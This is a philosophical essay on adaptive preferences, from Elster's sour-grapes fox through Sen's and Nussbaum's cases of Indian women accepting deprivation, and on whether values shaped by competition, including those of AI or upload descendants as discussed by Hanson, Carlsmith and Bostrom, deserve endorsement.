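# Adaptive preferences and the standing of values formed under competitive pressure

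## The question and the terms it needs

An adaptive preference is a want that has adjusted to what a person can get. The usual example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over how much such wants should count in judging what is good for a person. Writers on the far future now face a larger version of this problem. Some hold that we should endorse whatever values our descendants develop for themselves. Others reply that competition may largely determine those values, and question what the endorsement would then be worth.

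In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, the economist Robin Hanson made the case for endorsement against people who want to halt the development of artificial intelligence. Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever in a person codes for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and he holds that for at least ten thousand years most of this has been in culture and little in DNA. Engineers now build AIs to express human tendencies (his list includes laughter, friendship, law and liberty), and AIs that build further AIs will tend to pass these on. He concludes that AIs are our descendants, or "mind children", a phrase he takes from Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, and that fighting them for being strange is an evolutionary mistake. The essay's subtitle urges us to free them to adapt to new worlds and "choose what they will become". Much of the dispute is about the difference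 between adapting and choosing.

In the blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson concludes that even without AI, our descendants will probably soon hold values very unlike ours. He assumes that culture can mould people a great deal, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

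The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers him directly. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, grants for the sake of argument that human values have changed mainly through competition, accident and economic change, with little help from reflection. Suppose also that the resulting values would horrify us even after we had thought them through. Why, he asks, should we be pleased? People often reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad, too, that we had left the future alone. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection, and one traditional answer is that they would: explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he would come to agree. But that answer needs reason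 to have done the work, and Hanson denies that it did. (Carlsmith is not comfortable with the alternative either. He thinks Hanson is right to be uneasy about anyone trying to control what future people value.)

### Rights, values and standing

Endorsing people's right to develop their own values is different from endorsing the values they arrive at. A mother can hold that her grown son has every right to choose his own religion and also think that he has chosen a foolish one. Someone who holds the view at issue here, procedural endorsement, makes both judgements, endorsing the descendants' values because of how the descendants reached them, whatever those values turn out to be.

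A right to develop one's own values also has a limit: it protects a person from interference, but it doesn't obviously settle which people should come into existence. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally. The limit matters here because much of competition's effect comes from determining who comes into existence. Carlsmith adds that present-day AI training looks much less like choosing between buttons and raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.

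"Standing" is the claim a set of values has on other people's respect, and it takes three forms. Suppose a man could find only night work and, after some years, says he prefers nights.

- His preference may count as evidence that night work is good for him.
- It may entitle him to be left alone, so that nobody moves him to the day shift for his own good.
- It may be something to welcome, so that we would be content to see a whole town come to share it.

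A preference can have one of these forms of standing without another, so an argument that removes one is not enough to remove another. Someone who doubts that the man's preference shows much about his welfare can still think it outrageous to override him. And someone who would leave him alone need not hope that his children will have the same preference.

### Adaptive preferences and defeaters

Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) defines an adaptive preference as one that forms when a person's wants shift, without her being aware of it, to suit the options open to her. Colburn agrees with Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) framed the debate, that this undermines autonomy, and he attributes the damage to covert influence, meaning influence where the person necessarily does not know the explanation of her own preference. The fox in the fable could hardly go on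 calling the grapes sour if he knew he did so because they hang too high. Since the explanation has to stay hidden, he has not decided on the preference for himself. Character planning, Elster's name for shaping one's wants on purpose, can produce the same preference openly, as when a man who cannot afford meat sets out to learn to like beans. Colburn's account is procedural because it finds the fault in how the preference formed, whereas substantive accounts find it in what the preference is for, usually something that damages the holder's flourishing.

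The objections in the two sorts of account differ, and a distinction from the theory of knowledge shows how. A defeater is a consideration that removes the force of a reason. Pollock (1994) distinguishes two kinds in *Justification and Defeat*. If P is a reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were, without being a reason to deny Q.

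The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates rebutting and undercutting defeaters with everyday examples. A woman sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the field's owner tells her there are no sheep in it. His statement is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think her belief is false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, but the superintendent explains that red lamps light the assembly line. This explanation is an undercutting defeater because it removes the visitor's reason for thinking the widgets are red, though they may well be.

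The night worker's contentment is a reason to think that his job is good for him. A doctor's finding that night work is ruining his heart would rebut it. Learning that he would have grown content with any job would undercut it. Undercutting can be partial, since, as McGrath notes, defeat includes cases where a reason loses only some of its support. Suppose, to use invented figures, that nine in ten people with good jobs say they are content, against three in ten people with bad ones. Hearing a man say he is content then triples the odds that his job is good. If adaptation raises the share among people with bad jobs to six in ten, hearing him say so multiplies the odds by only 1.5. At nine in ten the multiplier is 1, and his contentment is no evidence either way. His contentment never becomes evidence that the job is bad at any of these levels of adaptation. So a procedural account alone supplies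 an undercutting defeater, and anyone who wants to say that the man's life is going badly needs a further, rebutting reason.

All this fits standing as evidence well. For the other two forms, the law is probably a better model, and the Encyclopedia suggests that epistemology took the idea of defeat from there. A contract can have an offer, an acceptance and consideration and still be void because of fraud. Whether adaptation spoils a claim to be left alone in the way that fraud spoils a contract is a moral question that the logic of evidence doesn't settle.

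### How competition shapes values

Competition can change what a population values in two ways. People may change their values during their lives, because those who hold on to unprofitable wants are worse off for it. Or, through selection, lineages with less competitive values may shrink as a share of the population, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ninety people love leisure and just replace themselves each generation, while ten live for work and double in number. After five generations there are still ninety leisure-lovers but 320 workers, so the leisure-lovers' share has fallen from 90 to 22 per cent without anyone revising a value.

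Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* places both routes under one idea, the "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether such a future would be bad. His main historical example is the spread of farming, where hunter-gatherers who lost their land moved away, died or took up farming. The population changed both because some people died and because others adopted a new way of life.

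The difference matters for the charge of adaptation. Colburn's covert influence happens in a person's mind. A worker who comes from a long line of workers and has always loved work may have no hidden influence in her history. Yet love of work is common around her for a reason unrelated to anyone's judgement that it is worth loving.

Selection may even favour letting descendants value what they like. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith lists ways in which good values might lose to others that are no better. One is that some agents may not care what their "mind children" value, and so save the resources their rivals use to keep values stable. If he is right, procedural endorsement could spread because it takes fewer resources, regardless of the arguments for it.

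The room competition leaves for values that bring no competitive advantage depends largely on income. People who earn well above bare survival can make time for poetry or idleness, or act on a principle that loses them money, while people at the margin mostly cannot. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the present surplus may be temporary, because income per head rises only while output grows faster than population. Population growth is now limited because most people have no great wish to maximise their offspring (few donate to sperm banks for that purpose, for example) and because human reproduction is slow, at about one child a year per couple and some fifteen years to maturity. Uploads, hypothetical software copies of human brains that think as the originals did, would escape the biological limit. A copy would be adult at once, and Bostrom puts the potential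 doubling time of an upload population at days or less. Selection would also remove the limit set by people's wishes, since uploads that wanted many copies of themselves would soon be the majority.

To illustrate the effect, suppose there are 1,000 uploads at first, each needing 1 unit of output a year to keep running, and that yearly output starts at 100,000 units. Suppose also that output doubles every year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and that the number of uploads doubles every month, which is slow by Bostrom's standard.

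| Months elapsed | Uploads | Output (units a year) | Income per upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 112,000 | 28 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 126,000 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 141,000 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 |

Early in the eighth month income reaches 1, and copying has to slow to the pace of output because another copy could not earn its upkeep. Economists call this a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth would keep pulling wages back down. Although uploads are workers, doubling their number would double output only if energy, materials and machines doubled too. Bostrom points out that even expanding into space at the speed of light would add resources only as a power of elapsed time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. A guaranteed income would not help for long, because unlimited copying would bankrupt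 the scheme.

The result depends on nobody restricting copying. Bostrom says he is not predicting this future, only arguing that we have no good reason to be confident it won't happen. Assadi names three things that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its rivals. If nothing else could stop it, the chance of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone puts the chance that there is no world government at 60 per cent, the chance that strong coordination is then also missing at 70 per cent, and the chance that the defensive advantage is missing as well at 60 per cent. They would have to accept a chance of about 25 per cent, leaving aside extinction or a seizure of power by AI.

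### The argument

The case against endorsing values that competition has shaped can now go into numbered steps.

1. Values that people develop for themselves have standing.
2. Values fitted to limited options are not values that people have developed for themselves.
3. Competition fits values to limited options.
4. So values formed under competition lack that standing.

The word "that" in step 4 matters because premise 1 gives one way for values to earn standing without ruling out others. Values formed under competition might still deserve respect because they are good values, or because interfering with their holders would be wrong. If the argument works, it is an undercutting defeater for procedural endorsement, which means it removes a reason to welcome the values without giving a reason to condemn them.

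It also doesn't support the opposite view, that whatever wins deserves to win. Bostrom's counterexample is a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing. Fitness and worth can still overlap. In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that kindness and friendship arose from harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not.

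Philosophers have disputed premise 2 the most. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) defends many supposed cases of sour grapes as fully rational preferences worth pursuing, and uses the agent's own appraisal to decide which preferences are worthy. On a view like that, if the night worker sees exactly how he came to prefer nights and still prefers them, his preference is as good as anyone's.

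The eight cases that follow test different premises. The fox tests premise 2 most simply. Women in India who accept deprivation and disabled people who value being disabled test it in real lives, by raising the question of whether a limit in someone's history stops a want from being her own. Farming societies that approved of hierarchy test premise 3, since competition may have changed farmers' minds or may only have spread the farmers who already thought that way. Uploaded workers selected for loving their work test premises 2 and 3 together, because selection can fill a world with such workers without any of them adapting. Uploaded minds that want to live whether or not they are happy, and descendants who value only having more descendants, test premise 1. Their wants could be entirely their own, and it would still be unclear what those wants show about their good or why anyone should welcome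 them. Our own values test the whole argument. If competition shaped them too, anyone who accepts all three premises must accept the conclusion about the values she uses to judge everybody else's.

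## The fox who decides the grapes are sour

Jon Elster used the fable to challenge utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. In his essay *Sour grapes* (1982), Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should decide who gets what, when the process that shaped those wants may have already settled the question. Suppose someone shuts the fox out of the vineyard. By this measure nobody has lost anything, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get any, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping him out. Elster aims the objection at every kind of utilitarian, including those who average welfare instead of adding it up and those who judge rules instead of single acts.

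A utilitarian cannot easily reply by asking how the fox formed its opinion. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, which includes Elster's essay, explain that utilitarians judge a state of affairs only by the welfare in it. Individual people matter to the total roughly as individual petrol tanks matter to a country's petrol consumption. This way of counting leaves out facts such as how a person came to want something.

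Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), separates two complaints. The first is that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so a government that aimed to satisfy wants would have no way to choose between policies. The second is that satisfying an adapted want doesn't seem good enough. The fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

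Elster thinks a drive changes the fox's desire "behind his back", so the fox neither tries to want the grapes less nor notices that he does. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this change as a reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the pain of still wanting something one can't have. Holton notes that the fable is slightly misleading because the fox also makes a mistake about the grapes, which aren't sour. He could have stopped wanting them without believing anything false. Elster prints a similar remark by S.-C. Kolm at the head of his chapter *Sour grapes*. Kolm writes that the fox's line would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire, but he reached it through an illusion about the grapes.

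### A path closes and reopens

In an invented example, a woman has three walks near her house: a cliff path, a river path and the verge of a main road. She rates them 10, 6 and 2. Then a landowner closes the cliff path. Within a month she tells friends that it was always windy and full of tourists, and she rates it 1, below the road. A drop to 6, level with the river path, would have been enough to stop her minding the closure. Elster regards this kind of overshooting as typical of adaptation. When the landowner reopens the path, she is walking it again by the weekend and rates it 10.

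Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), gives one explanation for both the overshooting and the quick return. On his reading, the walker never lost her wish to walk there. She covered it with a dislike and a habit of dwelling on the wind and the tourists, and she could drop both as soon as the gate opened.

If the local council had asked her during the closure how much she would gain from reopening the path, she could honestly have answered that she would gain nothing, because she would go on walking by the river. A week after the reopening, she would say she had gained 4 points a walk. Whatever the council decided, her preferences afterwards would make the decision seem right.

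Elster distinguishes adaptation from several other processes that can look like it. The walker might have learned something. While the cliff is closed, she spends months by the river, gets to know the herons, and comes to rate that path at 12, so she stays there when the cliff reopens. Or she might have closed the cliff path herself, perhaps by asking the landowner to lock the gate because she kept taking risks near the edge. Elster calls this precommitment, which changes a person's options but not her wants. His model is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks.

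In character planning, the walker notices that she is miserable at the locked gate, buys a bird guide and deliberately learns to love the river, until she likes it as much as she ever liked the cliff. Elster thinks that planners tend to raise their opinion of what they have, and by about the right amount, whereas the drive tends to lower a person's opinion of what she can't have. The table gives the walker's rating of the cliff, then of the river, in each case.

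| What happened | Path open | Path closed | Path reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 10, 6 | 1, 6 | 10, 6 |
| Learning | 10, 6 | 10, 12 | 10, 12 |
| Precommitment | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | 10, 6 |
| Character planning | 10, 6 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

While the path is closed, the walker who adapted, the one who learned and the one who planned all walk by the river and don't miss the cliff. Reopening the path shows which walker adapted, but it doesn't separate learning from planning, or either from habit. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses Elster's example of a farmer who returns to the country after working in the city. The farmer may know something about both lives that his neighbours don't, or he may just be hooked on the one he is used to.

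Mongin also doubts that ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero, can distinguish lowering one option from raising the others. Suppose the walker marks the cliff down and rates the three walks at 1, 6 and 2. If she instead leaves the cliff at 10 and marks the other two up by 9 points each, the ratings are 10, 15 and 11. The gaps between the walks are the same, so both sets of ratings describe the same preferences. The processes can also combine. A soldier who asks for a posting to the front gives up his own safer options, and if the fighting then makes him indifferent to danger, a drive has continued what he began by choice. If he asked for the posting to become braver, he was planning his character.

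So for Elster, autonomy depends on how a person's wants formed. A 2010 post about the book on the blog A Curious Miscellany of Items Philosophical, Historical, and Literary quotes him as saying that, for this reason, two people may have exactly the same beliefs and wants and still differ in autonomy.

### Why a hidden cause matters

Elster would say that the walker who adapted is not autonomous in her dislike of the cliff. But he admits that he has no satisfactory definition of autonomy, and he treats it as whatever remains once we set aside the wants produced by certain bad mechanisms. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Ben Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need some idea of what autonomy is before we can say which mechanisms damage it.

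Colburn then goes through Elster's hints about what separates the drive from planning. One is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. Another is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is getting hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens our autonomy. A more promising hint is that in planning, a person's wants about her own wants shape what she wants. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman hates washing the dishes but also wants to be a perfectly obedient wife, so without realising it she suppresses the hatred. A want about her wants has shaped her feelings, yet we suspect that someone drilled that want into her, or that she adapted to a society with few openings for an independent woman.

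In his own proposal, Colburn defines an autonomous person as one who decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. To decide for herself, she must be disposed to judge the thing valuable if she reflects on it, though she need never do so, and her reflection must be free of influences that would make the decision less her own. His main example is covert influence, which has to stay hidden to work. He illustrates it with a case from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. If someone tells one of them what happened, she may find reasons of her own for wanting ice cream, or she may come to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, she no longer sincerely holds a preference that the flashed frames alone explain.

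The walker who adapted is in the same position if someone convinces her that she thinks the cliff is windy only because it is closed, whereas the walker who planned her change could have explained it herself.

Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert holds only because he follows Elster in reserving the word for the fox's kind of change. Breakey describes a more respectable kind, which he calls Hellenistic after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person finds that wanting something out of reach makes her unhappy, and the want fades, sometimes with hardly any conscious thought. Suppose the walker had stopped caring about the cliff without ever mentioning wind. If a friend pointed out that she stopped because the path was closed, she could reply that this was a good reason to stop. She can accept the explanation once she knows it, so she has no covert influence to worry about, even though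 the change was largely unconscious. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster also prints at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain.

A change in preferences can be open and still be troubling. David Zimmerman worries about self-abnegation, in which a person whose options have shrunk drastically deliberately tries to get rid of the wants that make her unhappy. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), he reserves the term "character building" for projects guided by the person's own values. Someone who deliberately changes her tastes to avoid losing her living is hard to classify as a case of one or the other. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. He also concedes that his argument won't persuade people who understand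 autonomy differently or don't value it.

### Reasons that no longer fit the ranking

In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens argues that the fault in sour grapes lies in the preferences a person ends up with, which are incoherent, whereas character planning leaves her with coherent ones. As Colburn summarises the idea, sour grapes changes how a person ranks one particular thing without any reasoning about things of that kind. The walker who adapted still prefers the sea to rivers, still heads for the most exposed headland on holiday, and still recommends other cliff paths to her friends. She ranks only this cliff lower, though by her own reasons it should be at the top. The planner has changed her reasons along with her ranking. She now prefers the river because she cares about birds, and the river has more of them.

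*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) develops this into a charge of bad reasoning. A driver with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, then finds that he can't get the efficient car. His commute hasn't changed, so he has no reason to start ranking interiors first. He may properly treat the car's unavailability as one consideration in deciding which car to pursue, but it has no bearing on what makes a car good for him. The article is partly an answer to Dale Dorsey, who calls adaptation a red herring and argues that when an adapted preference is bad, something other than the adaptation makes it bad. If the article is right, some adapted preferences contain an error in reasoning that comes from the adaptation itself.

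A thorough self-deceiver, though, can pass Bovens's test where a careless one fails. Zimmerman imagines a fox who persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. This fox's opinion of the bunch above him now matches his opinion of vermilion grapes in general, but the height of the vine is still the only cause of both. Colburn sets Bovens's proposal aside because he agrees with Zimmerman that it misses such cases. That seems right if the aim is to decide whether a want is someone's own. Bovens's test still helps in practice, because an observer can often see a mismatch between someone's reasons and her ranking without knowing her history.

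### Endorsement on reflection

In his 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner argues that a preference can be rational even if it was formed in a bad way. According to Breakey, his central claim is that a preference deserves respect if the person could autonomously keep it, however she acquired it. Most of our tastes depend on past choices and on what happened to be available, and we still treat them as reasons to act. Breakey gives the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. Now an adult and free of them, she loves the game. Forbidding her to play because of what her parents did would only harm her again.

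On Bruckner's test, an adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it if she examined it, meaning that she would identify with the preference and with her reasons for holding it. Not every kind of reflection counts, because people can reflect on irrational preferences and still endorse them. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and endorse all three preferences. But he also thinks that requiring full critical reflection with complete information about the alternatives would be too demanding. The right standard must lie somewhere in between, and he admits that it needs more work. The walker who blames the wind would probably give up her opinion after a few minutes' honest thought, but if the test requires no more than that, many people whose mistakes go deeper will pass it.

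The planner passes easily. Breakey argues that most people who adapt for the sake of their own happiness will too, since nearly everyone wants to be happy. The exceptions are people who were wrong about what would make them happy and people who care more about something else, such as an ambition they can't give up without regret. A critic might add a gifted person who aims very low so that she'll never be disappointed, on the grounds that she is wasting her life even if she endorses it. Bruckner disagrees. The dispute is about whether her talent sets a standard that her life can fall short of, whatever she thinks of it, so her own reflection can't settle it.

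The obedient wife in Friedman's example shows where Bruckner and Colburn differ. If she would still approve of her obedience after reflecting on it, she seems to pass Bruckner's test. Colburn would also ask where she got the standards she used in that reflection.

Breakey, who defends adaptation himself, limits what follows from a person's endorsement. He thinks adapted preferences count in deciding what may happen to the person who has them, but count for little in deciding what resources and opportunities other people should get. The walker's contentment with the river is a good reason not to drag her up the cliff, but it gives the council no reason to conclude that nobody's children need a cliff path. Her preference made sense for someone facing a locked gate, and other people may not face one. They therefore have little reason to welcome the spread of her preference.

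### People who never gave anything up

Most of the cases so far have been about someone who wanted a thing and stopped wanting it, but Ivo has always loved work. He is one of the 320 workers descended from the original ten in the earlier example, where the workers multiplied and the leisure-lovers did not. He has read the population records, so he knows why people like him have become so common.

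Elster's drive has nothing to act on in Ivo's case. The walker's wants depended on what she could reach, but Ivo would turn down a life of leisure on full pay if someone offered it. Mongin discusses a formal criterion that Elster tentatively proposes, which is that a person's strict preference between two things should not reverse when her options change. The walker fails it when the gate closes and again when it opens, while Ivo passes. (Mongin also points out a problem with the criterion. Elster thinks people's wants became more autonomous with the Industrial Revolution, but in this example they also reverse their ranking of the old life and the new.) Elster also presumes that a person is autonomous if she would most like something she can't have, since her wants have evidently not shrunk to fit her options. If Ivo both wants and gets a life of work, he lacks that evidence in his favour,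 but so does anyone whose life has gone well.

Knowing his history does Ivo no harm either. He works because he finds it absorbing, and the records give him no cause to doubt that. Strictly, they don't explain why he loves work. If a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, the entry rule explains why the whole choir is in tune, but a particular alto sings in tune because of her ear and her teachers. Similarly, the explanation for Ivo's love of work lies in what his parents passed on to him. If their methods worked only because he was unaware of them, he fails Colburn's test, but so would a leisure-lover whose parents used such methods. Selection by itself involves no covert influence.

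Bovens would not object, because Ivo hasn't re-ranked anything. He admires effort in general and rates his own job accordingly. Ivo also passes Bruckner's test, perhaps too easily. He reflects with standards that he inherited along with his love of work, so his approval is unsurprising. Carlsmith's imagined beings who want to maximise suffering could pass in the same way. Bruckner designed his test to show which preferences a person has good reason to act on, and for that purpose Ivo's result seems acceptable. But passing the test gives other people no reason to be glad that Ivo's preferences have spread.

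The popularity of Ivo's values is no reason to think them good either. A visitor who polled his society would find that 78 per cent of people live for work, up from 10 per cent, and might conclude that people had discovered something about work. If the workers simply inherited their outlook, the 320 of them supply no more independent judgement than the original ten did. This is an undercutting defeater for the visitor's inference from how common a value is to how good it is. It does not weaken Ivo's own claim to have his wants count, or to be left alone with them.

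Premise 2 of the argument against endorsement, that values fitted to limited options are not people's own, therefore fails for Ivo. A person's wants can shrink to fit her options, or a population can fill up with people whose wants fitted the options from the start. The premise is plausible when a person's wants shrink, but competition can change who is in the population without changing anyone's wants. Anyone who objects to a world full of people like Ivo needs a different argument.

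Elster's challenge to utilitarianism is harder to escape. The fox would have been better off with the grapes, but we can't say that Ivo would be better off with leisure, which bores him. Still, Holton's worry about endlessly adaptable wants returns in another form. A government that could influence which families grew could make almost any arrangement satisfy people's wants by waiting until those who liked it filled the country. The process would have decided the matter in advance, as it did for the fox, but this time without changing anyone's mind. A utilitarian who considered only how satisfied people ended up would have no reason to prefer one such country to another where people were equally satisfied.

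Ivo also does well because most of these tests look for a change in the person. Someone whose options were so poor from birth that she never formed certain wants has given nothing up either, and she might pass as easily as he does.

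## Women in India who accept deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen was interested in people who had never had much to give up. Someone who has gone without a doctor all her life may not miss one, and she differs from the fox because she never tried to get what she lacks. Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) probably describes the same survey. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports in "Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options", a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*, that 45.6 per cent of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective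 word.

Indian widows tended to be especially short of food and medical care, yet they expressed less dissatisfaction than one would expect. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept a bad lot complain less, and that a utilitarian who adds up satisfactions fails to correct for this distortion.

If he is right, a widow's statement that she is well is almost no evidence of good health, though it is not evidence of illness either. Suppose that widows were as ill as widowers, and that the widowers answered accurately. Then out of every 100 widows, 45.6 were unwell and only 2.5 said so. An interviewer should put the chance that a widow was well at 54.4 per cent before speaking to her, and at 55.8 per cent after she said she was well, because 54.4 of the 97.5 widows who said so were well.

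There are reasons to be careful with the survey, however. Nussbaum points out that the men may account for part of the gap, since a husband used to his wife's care may feel unusually sorry for himself once she is gone. The two groups may also have differed in age. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, cites later figures in which about 55 per cent of Indian women over sixty are widowed, compared with about 15 per cent of men, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. So women often lost their husbands fairly young. Men could also remarry more easily, which may have left the sicker ones among the widowers. None of this seems likely to produce an eighteenfold difference. But in her account, Nussbaum bases the claim that the widows were really in worse health on what we know about widows in general, and she mentions no medical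 examination of the women who answered.

A widow may also have known that she was ill and kept quiet because she depended on the relatives who were listening. In that case her silence was not adaptation, because she was hiding a complaint.

Another survey from the same famine shows how much results can depend on whom interviewers ask. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the survey's finding that far more men than women had died. The interviewers had asked people at relief kitchens which of their relatives were dead. Most of those people were women, and a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family because she has a husband. More complete data showed that the balance of deaths between the sexes was about normal.

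Sen has better evidence that women were deprived, and it doesn't depend on what anyone said. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but about 93 in India. At the African ratio of 102, India would have had some 30 million more women. Women tend to outlive men when they get equal food and medical care, so the shortfall is a sign that Indian women were not getting them. In epistemological terms, the widows' habit of acceptance undercuts their reports of good health, and the death rates rebut the claim that women were doing as well as men.

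### How wanting less gets a person less

Sen also explains how acceptance can make deprivation worse. He starts from a model by the mathematician John Nash, in which two people can both gain by cooperating but must agree on how to divide the gains. What each would have without a deal affects how much each can demand. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains.

Suppose a husband and wife can produce 100 units a year together, while apart he would have 30 and she would have 10. Nash's bargaining solution gives him 60 and her 40, so that each gains 30. If her brothers then refuse to take her in, leaving her with nothing on her own, the split becomes 65 and 35.

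If her fallback position is 10 again, but she has come to believe that 30 units are all a woman needs and sees no gain in having more, the product of the gains, as the couple see them, is largest when he has 70 and she has 30. She loses 10 units because she doesn't think she has any use for them. Sen calls this effect the "perceived interest response". He doesn't commit to Nash's formula, and claims only that the less a person values her own welfare, the worse the deal she is likely to get.

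Sen thinks a person also gets a better deal if the family believes she contributes more. Punjab and Haryana, where women did little paid work outside the home, had 87 or 88 women for every 100 men, while the southern state of Kerala, where women earned more, had 103. A bad settlement tends to lead to another, because a woman who gets less schooling and work experience has a weaker fallback position later, and so may her daughters. He writes that severe inequalities often last because the people at the bottom come to think them legitimate. On this account, the wife's contentment is a poor guide to whether 30 units are enough for her, and is also part of the reason she has only 30.

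### Vasanti, Jayamma and the village women

Nussbaum adds three cases. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were bad, but that a woman has to put up with them once she has left her own family for her husband's. She eventually left him. In a later lecture, Nussbaum (2012) describes how Vasanti earned a little by making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops, borrowed from her brothers to buy a machine, and disliked depending on them. SEWA, an organisation for self-employed women, helped her get a bank loan, which she used to repay them. She and a friend now help other battered women report their husbands to the police.

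Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln that never promoted women and paid them less than men for heavier work. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't complain about any of this, though she was quick to defend herself against physical abuse.

The third case is a group of women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable clean water, but they had never known anything else and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Then the government ran a programme to raise their awareness. By the time Nussbaum spoke to them, they were protecting their food from flies and pressing the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They told her the biggest change was that they were cleaner.

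Elster's account of the fox covers none of these women well. It concerns people who wanted something and stopped, but Nussbaum thinks most of the cases that matter for women involve lifelong habit and a lack of information. Elster also sets aside wants that somebody else has deliberately instilled, yet John Stuart Mill thought women came to accept their position mainly in this way. In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill argued that men wanted willing wives and so used the whole of girls' education to teach submission.

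Nussbaum also thinks that Elster condemns changes that do people good. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and adjusted her ambition. These changes resemble the fox's, but nobody should encourage a short man to spend his life longing for a basketball career. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma's case is different because people have a right to fair pay. That claim requires a theory of what people are entitled to, which Elster doesn't supply.

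Nussbaum's own theory is a list of central human capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be. They include living a life of normal length, having bodily integrity, and playing. She thinks governments should ensure that people have these capabilities but shouldn't force anyone to use them, so a person with enough food remains free to fast. She intends the list as a basis for constitutional guarantees, and she knows that many women haven't wanted everything on it.

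Critics ask what gives her the right to tell these women what to want. She replies that tradition and intimidation can shape even people's wish for liberty, so never questioning existing wants may serve democracy badly. But she also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, that people's desires have no bearing on what is good. She thinks it matters that the village women were pleased with the changes and would not choose to go back.

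### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader agrees that an account of adaptive preferences needs some idea of what a good life contains. She limits it to basic flourishing, about which people in different cultures agree more. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, as quoted by LibreTexts, she defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for her basic flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in good conditions. Khader also words the last clause as a prediction that the person might change her mind if she scrutinised the preference and experienced better conditions.

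Each clause excludes some cases. Nussbaum's lost interest in opera didn't harm her basic flourishing, so the first clause excludes it. A rich man who risks his life climbing in winter has a preference that may well damage him, but he didn't form it in bad conditions, so the second clause excludes it. The third clause is the hardest to apply. A woman who grew up poor might fast for religious reasons until it harms her health. If we think she would have fasted the same way in a comfortable home, because her family would have had the same faith, her preference isn't adaptive, even if it worries us.

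The women outside Mahabubnagar meet all three conditions. Their acceptance left them malnourished, they developed it in a village without clean water, and they gave it up once they knew more and had some prospect of change.

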